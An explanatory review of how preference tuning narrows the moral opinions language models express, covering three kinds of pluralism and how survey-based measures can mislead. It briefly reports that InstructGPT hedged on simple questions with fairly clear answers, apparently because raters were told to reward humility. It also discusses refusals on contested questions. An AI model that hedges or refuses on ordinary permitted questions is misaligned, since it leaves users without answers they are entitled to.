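# How preference tuning narrows the moral opinions that language models express

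## How training gives a language model a spread of moral opinions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Post-training, which covers everything they do to the model afterwards, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. One part of post-training, preference tuning, makes the model more likely to produce the answers that people, or AI systems acting as judges, prefer. As a side effect, a tuned model (one that has been through post-training) tends to give nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same contested moral or political question, while a base model's answers vary.

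Suppose someone asks a base model 100 times, each time in a fresh session, whether the law should let doctors help a terminally ill patient die, and follows the question with the word "Answer". In this invented example, 50 of the continuations favour such a law, 30 oppose it, and 20 continue with unrelated text, such as another exam question or the middle of a news story, without answering. When the tuned version is asked the same question 100 times, 96 replies favour the law with safeguards, three oppose it and one gives no opinion. A real tuned model might instead produce 96 paragraphs that set out both sides without choosing one, but its replies would still typically differ in wording while taking nearly the same position, unlike the base model's.

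Base models can wander off the subject. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

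### From next-word probabilities to an answer distribution

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "Answer" it might assign 0.5 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. A separate step, called sampling, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Once a reply starts with "Yes", most of the likely continuations are arguments for yes, so an early draw can determine much of the reply.

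Whoever runs the model can adjust how it draws tokens with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly, and at zero the likeliest token is always chosen. If "Yes" has a 60% probability and "No" has 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the split to roughly 69–31, and 0.25 changes it to 84–16, with no change to the model itself. The variety an experimenter sees therefore depends partly on the temperature. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 from every model it compared, although the recommended setting for its base model is 1.0. The comparison needed matched conditions, but a temperature of 0.6 would change a 60–40 split to about 66–34.

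This makes "the model's opinion" an awkward phrase, because a user who asks once sees only one draw from the possible answers. A model's answer distribution is the share that each possible answer would take over a great many draws. Measuring it requires someone to judge which replies mean the same thing, since "Yes", "I'd support it" and a long paragraph about patient autonomy may all be the same answer. A population also has an answer distribution, which an opinion poll estimates. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answers with those of a chosen group of people, called the reference population, without first deciding whether a program can hold an opinion in any deeper sense.

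### Why a base model reproduces the views in its text

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a passage. The training program computes a penalty from the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is small if that probability was high, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty.

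Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that look alike up to the point where the writer takes a side on assisted dying, and 70 then support it while 30 oppose it. A model that gives "for" a probability of 99 percent does well on the 70 and very badly on the 30, for an average penalty of about 1.39. A probability of 50 percent lowers the average to 0.69, and the lowest possible average, 0.61, comes at exactly 70 percent. Minimizing the penalty therefore leads the model to match the proportions in the text, even though the procedure contains no rule about fairness or representation.

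*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how AI systems might represent diverse values, applies this reasoning to the opinions of internet users. It cautions that repeated passes over the same text can distort the proportions, as can cues in the text that hint at the answer. Such cues matter a good deal for moral questions. For example, the assisted-dying question should draw a different mix of answers when it is written in the style of a church newsletter than when it is written in the style of a student forum. A base model therefore has a spread of opinion for each setting in which the question might appear, rather than one spread of its own.

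Two papers make this argument more formally in terms of calibration, which means that answers a model gives with 70 percent confidence should be right about 70 percent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that if scaling a model's more confident probabilities up or down would lower the penalty, training should already have made that adjustment. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the idea to answers grouped by meaning, provided the model can in effect predict from the question alone how its answers will divide. A moral question has no answer key, so "right" can only mean matching what the writer of the passage went on to write. Applying the argument to moral opinions is therefore an extension, though it seems a reasonable one.

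Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would be far from matching people's opinions, because prolific bloggers count for far more than people who never post, and developers reshape the text heavily before training starts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Web pages make up 76 percent of the pretraining mix and academic documents another 14 percent, with code and mathematics supplying most of the rest. Filters for spam, length and other features, including one that kept only pages containing English, cut the web documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, so an opinion that a thousand sites copied word for word may count only once. A classifier whose examples of good text were mostly question-and-answer threads and chatbot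 conversations then scored the pages for quality. In one example from the paper, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages drop out and the top 5 percent appear seven times. These steps don't target moral opinions, but each one changes whose writing the model learns from.

The Olmo 3 base model also trains on a fair amount of assistant-like text. Late in base training, it goes through a shorter stage on selected material, in which about 6 percent of the tokens are instructions paired with answers and about 8 percent are worked reasoning of the kind that AI assistants produce. Developers still call the result a base model because they have not yet trained it to act as an assistant, but comparisons of the model before and after that training need to allow for this earlier exposure.

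### What post-training changes

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with these answers and continue the next-token training on them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors supplied example answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts. The penalty works as it did in pretraining, so the model still tends towards the proportions in its examples, but different writers produced those examples. If nearly all of them take one position on assisted dying, a model that imitates them faithfully will take that position too. The examples may also come from only a few sources. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the 2.3 million SFT examples for the reasoning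 version of Olmo 3 came from just two other AI models.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. To train theirs, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number, with a wider gap where the preference is more certain.

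The numbers reflect the preferences of a particular group. About 40 contractors did this work, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed about 73 percent of the time. To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor, so the data don't show whether contractors would have nearly all agreed on a given pair or split about evenly. The employer's instructions also influenced the choices. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. The same instruction might also shape replies on euthanasia.

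In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model can stop giving the lower-scoring answer without losing any reward, whereas pretraining would heavily penalize it for assigning almost no probability to the 30 dissenting passages.

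A second term in the training objective limits how far RLHF changes the model. It is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model that RLHF started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is only reliable on answers like the ones it learned from, and without a penalty the language model could end up giving only a single high-scoring answer. Developers choose the strength of the penalty. RLHF normally starts from the SFT model, so the penalty protects the spread of opinions that remains after the imitation stage, which may differ from the base model's.

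Some narrowing is intended. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a good model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. That is hard to dispute for factual errors. But the training procedure treats a minority moral view the same way as a misconception, because both are answers that score lower. The scores do not establish whether the moral view deserves that treatment.

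Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, has the same goal but needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. For each pair of answers in the preference data, it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, measuring both against the starting model. It makes the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

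An AI model can also do the judging. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a list of roughly ten written principles. A model first answered a provocative prompt, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had it criticise and rewrite its answer in the light of a principle, and trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model later produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices, along with human judgements of helpfulness, to train the preference model that supplied the reward. The values in such a system are easier to inspect than thousands of private ratings, but fewer people choose them. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research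 purposes, and one AI model's reading of each principle then decides many cases.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not use preferences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the reward as the output of a program, which might run code against its tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. No program can check an answer about assisted dying in this way. Such training can still affect moral answers indirectly, because it adjusts the same weights that produce them. A penalty for moving away from the starting model could limit this effect, but it is optional, and Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo 3's version of this stage has none.

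Developers have added more training stages since InstructGPT. According to Lambert, several now train a set of specialist models, each with its own imitation and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all; Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, had nine specialists. Comparing a base model with a released assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. Attributing a change to preference tuning requires versions of the model saved between stages, which most companies do not publish.

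This raises three questions about moral opinion. How much narrower is a tuned model's answer distribution than its base model's or the public's? Can the model still express the missing views in another form, for instance by laying out several views in a single reply or by arguing for one when a user asks? Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism along these lines. And do the remaining answers form one ethical outlook that is coherent across questions? A model could favour assisted dying in 96 replies out of 100, and be just as predictable on capital punishment and eating meat, without any common principle connecting the three.

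## Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism: Overton, steerable and distributional. A model can have any one of them without the others.

### The definitions

Under these definitions, an answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. The Overton window of a question is the set of its reasonable answers. Political scientists use the term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

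A set of responses has Overton pluralism if it contains every answer in the window. A single response can have it too, if it includes all of those answers. A model meets the condition if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its output on question x is exactly the window for x. Read strictly, the equation also excludes a reply that lists every reasonable answer but adds absurd ones, because that reply contains more than the window.

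A model has steerable pluralism with respect to a set of attributes, such as cultures, schools of philosophy or particular values, if, given a question and any attribute in the set, it produces a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. A response faithfully reflects an attribute if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. For example, a model that gives faithful Kantian and utilitarian answers but reduces Confucian ethics to proverbs is steerable with respect to the two European theories but not with respect to all three.

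A model has distributional pluralism relative to a reference population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely as that population to give each response.

### Three models and a divided public

Suppose that 60 percent of a country wants assisted dying to be legal for the terminally ill, 30 percent wants it banned, and 10 percent wants it to be available to any adult who asks. Suppose also that all three views are reasonable. Model A presents all three in every reply, even when a user asks for the case for just one. Model B states one view per reply, chosen at random in the proportions 60/30/10, even when a user asks for a particular view. Model C gives the majority view by default but argues faithfully for any of the three on request.

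| | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | Only across many replies | No | Yes |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |

Model A's replies don't match the population's, because hardly anyone answers a pollster by listing three positions. The model could add that 60 percent of the public holds the first view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving the level of support for each answer to guard against false balance. Readers would then learn the distribution of opinion, although the model's own replies still wouldn't follow it.

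Whether model B covers the window depends on how many replies someone collects. Ten replies include all three views about 63 percent of the time, and 30 replies do so about 96 percent of the time. A researcher with a large sample would therefore see all three views, but a user who asks once sees only one, and one user in ten gets the least popular view.

Model C shows default collapse, meaning that its answers concentrate on one view when users don't request a perspective. It can still express the other two views, but only for users who know enough to ask for them. If a tuned model favours assisted dying in 96 out of 100 default replies, those replies can't show whether it is like model C or unable to argue for any other view.

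### What resembles pluralism

Model C could write a hundred essays in favour of the majority view without repeating a sentence. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that outputs with a broad vocabulary can convey essentially the same meaning. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, shows how little vocabulary variety reveals. Every model it tested scored higher on a common measure of this variety than the matching human texts in every domain. Text length may explain part of the gap, but the models also scored higher on emails, where lengths were similar (107.3 to 149.8, compared with 101.5 for the human emails). Mistral Large ranked near the middle of the models for vocabulary, yet it kept opening its texts in the same ways. The benchmark didn't test moral opinions, but a model could just as easily express a single opinion in varied words.

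A spread of answers can also come from uncertainty. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine two populations looking at Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In the first, half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In the second, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. Both populations split 50/50, so a model that predicts 50/50 is right about both. But knowing how a viewer interprets the painting helps predict their response only in the first population.

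The same ambiguity arises with moral questions. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) points out that moral uncertainty concerns competing views within a single agent, whereas public disagreement is between people. Distributional pluralism does not distinguish between them, because it depends only on how often each answer occurs. A wide spread of answers is also not good in itself. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in their literature survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a concentrated distribution may be appropriate where the population strongly agrees.

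Neutrality is harder to separate from pluralism, partly because people mean different things by it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can fully achieve it, since a moderate view is itself a position and silence favours whichever side is stronger. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral reply as one where neither side's approval could rise without the other's falling, and where the two sides approve about equally. In its study, 7,434 Americans rated replies on 20 divisive issues. Replies with one short paragraph from each side met this standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 percent on average.

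Such a reply would still leave out the 10 percent in the assisted-dying example if its two paragraphs were for and against legalization. Adding their view would improve coverage but might make everyone else approve of the reply less. Matching the population isn't neutral in either sense, because if nine people in ten held one view, a model with distributional pluralism would favour it in nine replies out of ten.

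Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, compared how many views models cover with how politically slanted people had judged the models to be in an earlier study. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, but this could easily be chance because the comparison included only seven models. Whether or not the correlation holds, coverage and neutrality are different, because a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while omitting every minority view.

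A refusal can also seem neutral. Stray and colleagues note that it may have no slant, yet it presents none of the views in the window. Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal from avoidance, in which the model gives a related reply without answering. In their example, a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies with the ages of the pupils. Either behaviour could be part of distributional pluralism only if the reference population declines to answer about as often.

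Personalization aims to give each user a suitable reply. Suppose a model worked out what each user already believed about assisted dying and agreed with it. Across a representative group of users, its replies would split 60/30/10, but each user would see only their own view. The definition of distributional pluralism excludes this case because it compares answers to the same prompt, but a researcher who pooled ordinary conversations could mistake the case for distributional pluralism. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* gives some support to this concern, reporting that models cover fewer views once a user's own belief is revealed. Steerable pluralism differs from personalization because the user chooses the perspective and can ask for one they reject.

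### Why a claim needs a named population

The claim that a model "reflects public opinion" is incomplete if the public isn't specified. Wu and Bodhwani therefore classify research along two dimensions: the kind of pluralism, and whose judgements define success (those of a whole population, particular countries or regions, or subgroups within a population). They use a hypothetical question with two possible answers to show why the second dimension matters.

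Two groups of equal size answer the question. In the first, 80 percent choose A, and in the second, 20 percent do, so half of all the people choose A. A model that answers for each group separately reverses these rates, choosing A 20 percent of the time for the first group and 80 percent for the second, but it also chooses A half the time overall.

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Mismatch |
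|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The mismatch is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to agree. If the groups were regular churchgoers and everyone else, and A were a ban on assisted dying, the model would attribute to each group the view that most of its members reject, yet still match perfectly overall. A model that ignored the groups and chose A half the time for both would also match perfectly overall, but with a mismatch of 0.3 in each group. The example shows only that an average can conceal such errors, and isn't evidence that any real model makes them.

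Comparing ever smaller groups is not a complete remedy, because a survey that splits respondents by age, gender and religion at once may have only a handful of people in each group. The apparent differences between groups may then be noise.

Evaluating whether a model can be steered to a group's views also requires evidence about that group. If a user asks for a Catholic view of assisted dying, a changed reply shows only that the model responded to the word "Catholic". Whether the reply is faithful depends on what Catholics think, and they may disagree among themselves. If the model is steered to an ethical theory instead, such as utilitarianism, evaluators can check whether the answer follows from the theory without survey data.

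Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani collected, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and an actual population whose judgements they used. Some covered several combinations of the two, for a total of 38: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. All four Overton cases used a whole population, and under the survey's criteria, none examined whether the Overton window differs between countries or subgroups.

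It isn't obvious which population's opinions a general-purpose assistant should match. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem for ChatGPT, and add that for many open-ended questions nobody has collected data on how often people give each answer. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, list global users, local communities, experts in the field and historically marginalized groups as candidates. They also warn that opinions shift over time and that inequality shapes the distributions surveys find, so copying a distribution may reproduce existing exclusions. Statistics can estimate what a population thinks once someone has judged who should count.

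### Who decides what is reasonable

The definition of a reasonable answer sets no threshold for "significant swaths", and its alternative test, suggestive evidence, is hard to apply to moral views because people disagree about what would count as evidence. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people in a free society will hold conflicting but reasonable views, and who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Too loose a standard can lead to false balance, in which a reply presents weak positions as if they were as credible as strong ones.

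One possible procedure is to survey people, group similar answers, and keep those whose support passes a threshold. In the assisted-dying example, a 5 percent threshold keeps all three views, but a 15 percent threshold removes the smallest. Model A would then fail the strict definition of Overton pluralism without having changed, because it would present an answer outside the window. Using the 15 percent threshold to filter unacceptable answers out of a distributional model would change its target from 60/30/10 to about 67/33.

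Poole-Dayan and colleagues estimated windows from the opinions of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions. Participants wrote their own views and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used an algorithm to group people who voted alike and treated each group as holding a distinct view. A reply covered a view if the group's members rated the reply, on average, at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective. Participants' own reactions define the views under this method, but researchers must still decide how much each view counts. A question about gun control produced six views. A reply covering only two of them, one held by 61 percent of participants and the other by about 5 percent, would score 0.33 if all views counted equally, or about 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its support.

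Even "covering" a view has more than one meaning. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions for an AI judge. The judge originally estimated whether a user would feel that the entire reply represented their view, which tended to favour one-sided replies. Under the new instructions, it checked whether the reply contained at least one clear perspective matching the user's. Model A could score badly under the original instructions and perfectly under the new ones.

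Someone also has to decide which views and categories the survey will recognize. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, the variety of a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, which gives affected people a say over the categories, the evidence and the rules for combining judgements. A model could present all three views on assisted dying and still lack procedural pluralism if, for example, disabled people had no say in how the options were framed.

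*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) offers a partial solution to such disputes. For judging whether a model had a principled reason for revising an answer, it suggests reporting separate scores under different stated standards. One standard might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while another might also accept lived experience and moral intuition. Researchers could likewise publish results for a strict and a generous version of the Overton window. Readers could then see whether a finding depends on the version used, though somebody would still have to choose the versions.

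### Why one model may not have all three

Overton and distributional pluralism conflict on any prompt where people disagree and each person states just one view. On assisted dying, Overton pluralism requires every reply to contain all three positions, while distributional pluralism requires 60 percent of replies to contain only the majority position. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two may conflict. Steerable pluralism is compatible with either, because it concerns how the model responds after a user specifies a perspective.

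A flexible model could come close to having all three by responding differently to different prompts. It might present the full range of reasonable views when someone asks for advice, argue for one view on request, and draw a single view at random when a researcher asks it to simulate a survey respondent. This doesn't settle what the model should do when the user doesn't indicate which behavior they want. A model can also lose one kind of pluralism while gaining another, and *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that this is largely what happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant.

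## How the spread of opinion is measured, and where the measures mislead

Researchers usually test a model for distributional pluralism by comparing its answers with those in an opinion survey. Many follow a procedure that Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the steps. The researcher gives the model the question and the possible answers, labelled A, B, C and so on, followed by the word "Answer". From the model's next-token probabilities, the researcher keeps only those of the answer letters, scales them up so that they add to one, and treats the result as the model's answer distribution. If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, the researcher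 can ask the question many times and count the replies.

### Entropy and three distances

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) quotes an OpinionQA question about what priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. Of the people surveyed, 53.8 percent chose "a top priority", 34.0 percent "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2 percent "a lower priority" and 3.9 percent "should not be done". One crude model might pick among the four answers at random, and another might always pick "a top priority", the most popular answer.

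Entropy measures how spread out answers are. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the answers, where p is each answer's share. The public's entropy on this question is 1.49 bits. The random model's is 2 bits, the highest possible with four answers, and the other model's is zero. Dividing by the maximum gives normalized entropy (0.74 for the public), which can be compared across questions with different numbers of answers.

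Entropy does not depend on which answers are popular. A third model could reverse the public's shares, so that 53.8 percent of its answers opposed the spending, and still have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Researchers therefore also need to measure the distance between a model's distribution of answers and the public's, and they commonly use one of three measures.

One measure is total variation, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is the mismatch in the earlier example of churchgoers and everyone else.

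Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To understand the divergence, suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the survey or from the model, then shows a friend only the answer. The divergence is the average amount of information the friend gains about where the answer came from. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and one bit if they have no answers in common. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) gives the formula as ½ Σ [p log₂(p/m) + q log₂(q/m)], where p and q are the two shares of each answer and m is their average. Readers have to check whether a paper reports the divergence or the distance, because the random model's divergence from the public is 0.14 but its distance is 0.37.

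Wasserstein distance treats the answers as positions on a line, here 1 to 4, and measures how far the shares would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. For the random model, the gaps after the first, second and third answers are 0.29, 0.38 and 0.21, which add up to 0.88.

| | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
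|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random model | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Always the top answer | 0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Public's shares reversed | 1.49 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.76 |

The random model is closer to the public than the model that always picks the top answer when measured by total variation or Jensen-Shannon distance, but further away when measured by Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are. The random model gives half its answers to the last two options, which only 12 percent of people chose and which are far from the popular ones. The other model's main error is to place 34 percent of the public one option away from the answer they chose.

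The medical benchmark *AcuityBench* (2026) shows why order can matter when comparing answers. It compares models with human raters on how urgently patients need care, and uses Wasserstein distance to penalize answers that are far from the raters' in severity. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which questions have ordered answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, judged that only about 40 percent of OpinionQA's answer sets are ordered. Even on the education question, treating "a lower priority" as equally far from "important" and "should not be done" is a guess.

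The example also shows that a model can look fairly representative when it is only guessing. This is a particular risk with base models, which may spread their probability over the answer letters because they can't interpret the format. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between several models and the American public on a set of survey questions. For Llama 2 13B, the average distance was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 afterwards. These happen to equal the distances of the random model and the top-answer model in the table, but an average over many questions isn't comparable with a single question, so the match isn't evidence that the base model was guessing. The distances alone can't rule out guessing either, and Sorensen and colleagues call for more work on the role of entropy.

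### Changing the order of the answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested directly for guessing. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They then compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. People's answers are evenly divided on some questions, such as whether they are male or female, while nearly everyone gives the same answer to others, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. The entropy of the base models' answers hardly changed from one question to the next and depended much more on the size of the model.

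The letters explained much of this. All the models had some tendency to pick or avoid the letter A regardless of which answer it stood for, and this bias was strong in the smaller ones. To remove it, the researchers asked each question with the answers in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. Base models of every size then had a normalized entropy close to 1 on every question, meaning their answers were almost uniformly random.

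Tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but they were also closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. Even for GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, only 6 of the 25 answer distributions were closer to the census.

Shuffling the answer options can make a fixed habit look like a spread of opinion. Suppose a model always answers A. On the education question in its original order, it always chooses "a top priority", so its entropy is zero. Averaged over all 24 orders, each answer gets 25 percent, so entropy rises to 2 bits and total variation from the public falls from 0.46 to 0.38, even though the model is no more representative. Calculating entropy separately for each order would reveal the habit, because every result would be zero.

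Near-random answers can also make a model seem to represent particular groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' opinions best matched those of people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes, and poorly matched those of people who were widowed or over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their own analysis on the same opinion surveys and found that the well-matched groups were those whose answers were closest to uniform. The poorly matched groups were furthest from uniform, so a model that answered at random would produce the same ranking.

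This is a serious problem for any claim based on letter probabilities that base models reflect the public's range of moral views, but it doesn't show that base models lack such a range. Most of the census questions ask about the respondent's own life, and a model that hasn't been told whom to describe has little basis for an answer. A base model might also reproduce a range of views in ordinary prose but fail to attach them to answer letters. Better evidence that base models reflect the public's range would be that, after the answer options are shuffled, entropy is high on questions that divide the public and low on questions where people agree.

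Order effects persist. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the model was small, with 3.5 billion parameters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the proposed remedies and reports that neither telling a model the order is random nor having it reason step by step removes the bias. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4 chose the answer in the same position up to 92 percent of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem.

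### Forced choices and free replies

Scaling up the letter probabilities so that they sum to one hides how often a model would have given any of the listed answers. Suppose a base model gives the four letters a combined probability of 40 percent, split exactly as the public splits, and gives the other 60 percent to unrelated text. Its total variation distance from the public is zero after scaling, but 0.6 if the unrelated text is counted as an "other" category. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* includes such a category and sets the human share of it to zero. A similar problem arises when researchers count replies and discard the unusable ones. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models gave unusable replies far more often than tuned models did, for example by listing several options. If researchers discard these, they compare the tuned model's usual behaviour with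 a minority of the base model's.

Tuned models are better at following the multiple-choice format, but the probabilities they assign to the answer letters can be a poor guide to what they write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two and found that the probabilities "heavily" misrepresented the written answers. The problem is likely to be worse on sensitive topics, because a model may well refuse to answer, and a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" contains no answer letter.

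*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of forcing models to choose an answer. It used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the researchers gave ten tuned models the options without telling them to pick one, four never did, and each of the others failed to at least about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. The model argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22 and refused in only six. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to choose, so those studies could not have recorded a balanced reply.

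The researchers then forced the models to choose, in one version by adding that the user would otherwise lose their job, and tried ten slightly different phrasings of the question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Because the temperature was zero throughout, repeating the same phrasing would have given the same answer each time. With only one phrasing, the researchers would have measured an entropy of zero on every proposition and missed this variation.

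Röttger and colleagues also asked the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most of the written ones, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Noise alone should have produced changes in both directions, so the format seems to push these models towards one answer. Both models date from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later ones would be more stable.

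The format still mattered in 2026, when Merzlyakova and colleagues asked three small tuned models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender in three formats: multiple choice, ratings of agreement with each answer, and free text. Of the three models, Mistral 7B was the closest to the public in multiple choice and free text but the furthest from it in ratings, and Gemma 12B showed the opposite pattern. Some of the difference between formats arises because the researchers averaged the ratings before turning them into a distribution, which smooths out extreme answers and brings all three models closer to the public.

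### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model can also estimate the public's answers directly, for instance by writing "A: 55%, B: 30%, C: 10%, D: 5%". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with two ways of sampling: reading the letter probabilities, and asking the model to write 30 answers as if from 30 people. They first tested a biased coin, giving the model the probability of heads and asking it to simulate a flip. Its probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the given odds, but its results were much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the odds.

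The researchers then asked tuned models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Democrats or women, on political questions, international surveys and a new survey about books. The figures below are average total variation distances between the models' answers and the group's real answers.

| | Stated distribution | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
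| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform distribution, which reflects no knowledge of the answers, would score 0.363. All three models did worse than this when measured by letter probabilities, but better when measured by the other two methods. Meister and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to the letter probabilities being concentrated on one or two answers.

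This seems to conflict with the finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that even tuned models' answers are more spread out than people's. The two studies used different questions, and only one asked models to speak for a group. Averaging over answer orders may also explain some of the difference. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whichever answer it labels, its answers look very concentrated in any single order but much less so when averaged over shuffled orders.

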